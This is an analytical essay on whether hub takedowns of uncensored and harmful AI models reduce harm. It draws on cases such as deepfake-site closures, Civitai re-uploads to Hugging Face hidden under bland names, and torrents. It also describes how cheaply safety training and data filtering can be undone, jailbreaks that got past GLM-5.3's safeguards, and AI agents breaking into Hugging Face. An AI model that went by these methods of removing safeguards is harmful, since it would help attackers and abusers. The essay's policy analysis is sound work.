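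Even with those doubts, many developers seem to take whichever uncensored model is easiest to install, out of the thousands available. This is encouraging for moderation in general, but less so for Hugging Face acting alone. If Hugging Face removed Dolphin, developers who install it from Ollama's registry might not notice. If Ollama removed it, some would switch to another model in the registry, and others would have to find the files and set them up by hand. Hubs could achieve much more by acting together, at least against people who choose models for convenience.

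The study classed 411 of the applications, a quarter of the total, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for things like hacking, fraud or writing malware. It classed the rest as ambiguous. People posted these projects publicly under an account name, so they reveal little about criminals who keep their tools private.

Some users of uncensored models never visit a hub. The researchers found 110 applications that mention Telegram, a messaging service where developers can run an uncensored model as a chatbot for other people. Anyone who has the model's files can serve thousands of people who couldn't have installed it themselves. Hub moderators can't shut down such a bot, although Telegram could.

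### From Civitai to Hugging Face

404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* found that users had re-uploaded to Hugging Face more than 5,000 models removed from Civitai, an image-model hub. In May 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai had banned models made to reproduce real people's likenesses, and it then deleted at least 50,000 of them. Most of the re-uploaded models depicted female celebrities, and 404 Media had earlier reported that people were using such models to make sexual images without consent.

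Civitai had given uploaders a short period before the models disappeared, and volunteers used that time to organise an archive. Hundreds of people joined their chat channel, and some shared software that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. They gave the copies bland names such as "Test model", so a search for a celebrity's name on Hugging Face would not find them. The archivists built a separate website, which users needed to match the old names with the new pages.

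The journalists could trace the copies because two researchers at the University of Zurich, Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, had recorded the deleted models' names and digital fingerprints. Hugging Face could have used the same fingerprints to find any unaltered copies, even under new names. The company did not answer 404 Media's questions. Its consent rule covers sexual content, not likenesses in general, so it may not have considered all 5,000 models violations.

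404 Media found about one re-upload for every ten models Civitai had deleted. There may have been other copies it didn't find, and the volunteers were still uploading when it published, so this ratio doesn't show that Civitai's ban was 90% effective. The ban did make it harder to come across a model of a particular woman by accident, because people could no longer find it by browsing Civitai and had to know that the archive existed. But if the model of her was among the 5,000 re-uploads, anyone who used the archive could still get it easily.

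### How big is the torrent layer?

Torrents should be the hardest copies to remove because no company hosts them. But a torrent works only while at least one user, called a seeder, is online sharing a complete copy. The number of seeders is therefore a rough measure of how likely a model is to remain available if every hub deletes it.

Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises a service that turns Hugging Face models into torrents that "can never be taken down." In autumn 2026, the page listed one seeder for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a popular 765-gigabyte Chinese model. Other trending models with a seeder count had between one and nine. The page also shows "1,240 seeding" beside an unnamed model, but only to illustrate how the service is supposed to work after Hugging Face removes a model.

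A single seeder is an unreliable backup. With an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, that person would take about 17 hours to send one copy of the DeepSeek model, and the download would stop if they switched off their computer. The problem is common enough that llama.garden, another site that lists model torrents, has a form for reporting torrents that nobody can download because they have no seeders.

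Pirate Face also depends on the hub it is meant to replace. Users can submit only models that are already on Hugging Face, and the torrents can also fetch files directly from there. The company says more than 669,000 models are eligible to be copied. Its feed of recent activity included a model with "Heretic" in its name, so that activity extends to uncensored derivatives.

These numbers are low partly because people have little need for torrents now. Few will leave a computer running to share a file that anyone can get faster from Hugging Face, but a takedown would give them a reason to start. LLaMA spread by torrent in 2023, when many people wanted it and Meta's approval process was the only official way to get it. People would probably seed a famous model again after a takedown, but they might not seed an obscure fine-tune, because somebody would have to save it beforehand and then keep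 sharing it for the few people who wanted it.

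## Does it help to make harmful models harder to get?

Defenders of hub moderation argue that making harmful models harder to get reduces harm even when copies survive, because some people won't bother to look for them. The closest evidence on whether this works comes from research on what happened after several sexual deepfake websites closed.

### After the deepfake sites closed

When Reddit removed its r/deepfakes forum in early 2018, a replacement appeared within eight days. The new site, MrDeepFakes, grew into the largest one devoted to making and discussing deepfakes, according to *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (2023). By November 2023 it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people, and visitors had watched them more than 1.5 billion times, according to research quoted by WRVO (2025), an American public broadcaster. MrDeepFakes shut down on 5 May 2025, after a service provider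 dropped it. The US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, looked for the effects on three other sites: 4chan and two that they don't name. They counted weekly posts from November 2024 to September 2025. To estimate what would have happened without the law and the shutdown, they compared each site's deepfake section with a mix of its other pornographic sections that had closely tracked it beforehand.

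Activity rose on all three sites. The deepfake section of one unnamed forum gained 737 more posts a week than the mix predicted, and 111 more newly active contributors. On the other unnamed site, the section for AI-generated material gained about 103 posts a week, while sections for "fakes" and celebrities showed no significant change. A 4chan board for sexual requests gained nearly 3,300 posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 threads there, 86% opened with a request for a deepfake, mostly of private individuals such as girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

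Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity around without reducing it. Their data show more clearly that activity didn't fall than that it moved. An earlier count they cite puts MrDeepFakes at 48,734 posts in total, or fewer than 200 a week. A single forum's gain of 737 a week can't all have come from MrDeepFakes users posting at their old rate. Better image tools probably account for some of the growth, but the comparison can't separate out their effect because they would do little for the other kinds of pornography it includes. The forum's rise also began in March, before the House vote.

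The researchers saw no sign that any of the three sites was taking deepfakes down, so displaced users could also move to them easily. Enforcement has since become more active. Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reported that the US government seized two deepfake sites under the Act in June 2026, nine months after the study's data ended.

A larger problem with applying these results to model hubs is that the study counts only people who post or ask for deepfakes, who are the most committed users. MrDeepFakes had about 1,900 contributors but 1.5 billion views, and someone who watched a video out of curiosity may not have looked for another site. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro think the audience probably grew too, because requests did, but they didn't measure it. On a model hub, the people who download models are the equivalent of that audience,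 and they are the ones friction is supposed to stop.

Other takedowns have had mixed results. In reviewing earlier research, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite some bans that reduced activity on the platform that imposed them and others that pushed people into less visible places. After Congress passed two laws against online sex trafficking in 2018, two large advertising sites stopped operating, but within months offshore sites had more advertisements and visits. When an internet provider cut off the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in August 2022, users moved to the forum's own Telegram channels. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) found that activity on Telegram at times exceeded activity on the forum, and that a rival forum gained no significant traffic.

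Making a model harder to get should deter casual users more than forum regulars. Kiwi Farms had an administrator who could tell everyone where to go, and Civitai's archivists had a chat channel and advance warning. Someone who wants an uncensored model for a weekend project has no such help and must find a mirror alone. The habits of application developers offer indirect support, since many of them use whichever uncensored model installs with one command. However, those developers had an easy option, and their habits don't show how people act when they have just lost one.

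### An invented example

Making a harmful model harder to get may stop all but a few of the people who want it, but how much this reduces harm depends on how much damage the people it stops would have done. Suppose 1,000 people want a harmful model and a takedown stops 990 of them. If each would have done the same amount of damage, total damage falls by 99%.

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 are skilled and determined, that each of the ten has a 10% chance of causing a disaster with the model, and that all ten find a mirror. The chance of at least one disaster is

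1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the other 990 could never have caused a disaster, the chance was also 65% before the takedown, so turning them away made no difference.

Sexual images of real people and small-scale fraud resemble the first case, while a weapon that could kill thousands resembles the second. Hacking has elements of both. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described security researchers' concern that cheap, capable open models were making it easier for attackers to automate their work. Making harmful models harder to get could stop many of those attackers, but it would do little to stop a practised group that wants to shut down a hospital.

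The 99% figure is too optimistic for most real harms, because some people cause more harm than others. If the ten who get through had been making 30% of the images, the takedown prevents at most 70% of the images. Counting images also understates the harm one determined person can do, since a single picture can spread through a whole school.

The 65% estimate is too pessimistic in some ways, because it assumes that anyone with the skill to misuse a model would also persist until they found a copy. Someone who knows a great deal about viruses may not know where to find a torrent. If five of the ten gave up, the risk would fall to 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

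It also assumes that unskilled people are harmless, which becomes less true as models do more of the skilled work. If each of the other 990 people has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster with the model's help, the total risk before the takedown is 1 − 0.9¹⁰ × 0.999⁹⁹⁰, or about 87%, and the takedown lowers it to 65%. That is a real reduction, but the remaining risk is still unacceptable. A model that can guide a novice through an attack is therefore more dangerous, but there is also a stronger case for making it harder to get.

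### Finding a copy or making another

All these figures are based on the assumption that people stopped by a takedown won't remake the model themselves. That assumption is safer when the model is expensive to remake.

Models of named people are usually easy to remake. Hawkins and colleagues attribute their rapid growth mainly to efficient fine-tuning, and 80% of the "Celebrity" models they found on Civitai were small add-ons to a general image model. Someone with photographs of the victim can make such an add-on again. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a survey of 221,304 Civitai uploads from before the site's ban, found that 15% reproduced real people. A general undressing tool can also replace a model of one particular woman. After the ban, *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) searched Civitai and Hugging Face for terms common in abusive image-making, such as "undress", and found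 more than 29,000 models, though many may be harmless because some of the terms were as broad as "realistic".

Removing a model of a woman's likeness can still help her. A stranger who would have used it on impulse may not have the photographs or the patience to make another, and the takedown also removes a page that advertises her as a target. Removal helps much less against a former partner who has hundreds of pictures of her.

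Uncensored text models cost more to remake as they get larger. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has 320 billion parameters. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an uncensored version for testing with about $4,400 of computing, and estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered version refused 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests, compared with more than 90% for the original, and did no worse on science questions. A criminal gang can easily afford $1,200, but a teenager probably can't, and running the finished model takes data-centre hardware anyway. Removing ready-made copies therefore makes such models somewhat harder for amateurs to get. But modified versions were online within days of the release, so a hub would have to act fast.

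### When the base model is the hazard

GLM-5.3 is also dangerous without modification. Anthropic's report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that the model could build complete, working cyberattacks on its own. In one set of tests it succeeded almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. Simple techniques that left the weights unchanged got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in at least 64% of simulated tests. If Hugging Face deleted every derivative of GLM-5.3, an attacker could still download the original and get most of what the derivatives offered.

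Other testers broadly agree that the model is strong. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Vonk points out that Anthropic profits when customers distrust open competitors. This is a reason to read Anthropic's framing with care, but its finding is hard to dismiss given the other two assessments.

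It is less clear whether attackers have made much use of the model. Blanco (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3* that by 6 October, more than a month after the weights came out, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to it. Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks does count against predictions of immediate catastrophe, but a month is a short time to investigate a break-in, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

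An article in Lawfare called the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urged governments to work harder on tightening security. The history of Mythos Preview suggests that even temporary limits on access can be useful. Anthropic announced the model five months before its report on GLM-5.3, and Fasano and colleagues say that in that time trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai created a much shorter delay when it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with security partners, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. In both cases the developer created the delay before anyone outside had the files. A hub that removes derivatives can't create a comparable delay while it still hosts the base model.

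### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Developers can make some hazardous derivatives harder to replace by filtering dangerous material out of the data they first train a model on. If someone then removes the model's refusals, it will answer questions about weapons, but the answers won't be much help because the training data left out the relevant material. To make the model dangerous, someone has to gather that material and train the model on it. If a hub removed the retrained model, anyone who wanted to replace it would have to repeat that work, which takes more than a single command.

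*Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this approach by filtering out biology text that could help someone make a weapon. The filtered models scored low on questions used as a proxy for such knowledge, and their general abilities were unaffected. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, a few hundred steps can undo safeguards that developers add after the main training, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

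Training for 10,000 steps costs little, though. Maiwald and colleagues, who include researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to train a model, and they note that some attackers have neither.

They then ran their own experiment on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as chatbots learn from text. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering out viral proteins had the intended effect. As the models grew, the filtered versions improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in non-viral proteins, but only about 36% as much for viral proteins. Most of the loss came from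 a single family of viruses.

Then the researchers trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out, which restored almost all the lost performance. This took at most about $80 of computing per model. The cost rose with the size of the model, so filtering might hold up better in a model as large as GLM-5.3, though how much better is a guess. GLM-5.3 has more than 40 times as many parameters as the largest model in either study.

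These results suggest that getting the data is the main obstacle, because almost anyone can afford $100. For viral proteins, the data is easy to get because public databases contain the sequences. Collecting the right technical documents for a language model may take expertise. But if one person does that work and uploads the dataset, nobody else has to, so a hub that removed the retrained model but left the dataset up would achieve little. Once a retrained model is public, it is also as easy to copy as any other model.

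Filtering also works better for some subjects than others. A developer can leave most papers on dangerous viruses out of the training data without harming a model that drafts contracts. Hacking is harder to isolate because the same knowledge helps programmers fix security flaws and attackers exploit them. Filtering would therefore probably do least to weaken the derivatives that most worry security researchers in 2026.

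### Who else a takedown stops

Takedowns block some people who have good reasons for wanting the model. Hugging Face had such a reason in July 2026, when AI agents broke into its systems and commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack, so it used an open-weight model. *When guardrails go wrong*, an essay published by DeepLearning.AI, treats the episode as a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. The episode is a good argument against restricting open-weight models in general, but a weaker one for keeping every uncensored derivative online, unless the defenders needed a model with its refusals removed.

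Some defenders need uncensored models. A security team that tests its own network has to write working attacks, and a model with ordinary safeguards may refuse to help. Safety researchers use uncensored models to learn what a base model can do without its refusals, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3. Anthropic could easily spend $4,400 to make its own, but a graduate student would probably have to download one.

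Friction may even stop more of these people than criminals. A hospital's security staff may have rules against installing files from an anonymous torrent, but criminals don't have to follow such rules. The hidden trojans in uncensored models on Hugging Face show why the rules are sensible. In the invented example, if 400 of the 990 people the takedown stopped were doing legitimate work, the 99% reduction in harm would come with a large loss that the calculation leaves out.

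People who know the technology well disagree about this. Weidmann, Heretic's author, calls safety training "censorship". Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards on their own, but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. His argument is strongest for large models such as GLM-5.3, which cost thousands of dollars to uncensor. Taking down a small model has little benefit if anyone can uncensor the original with a single command.
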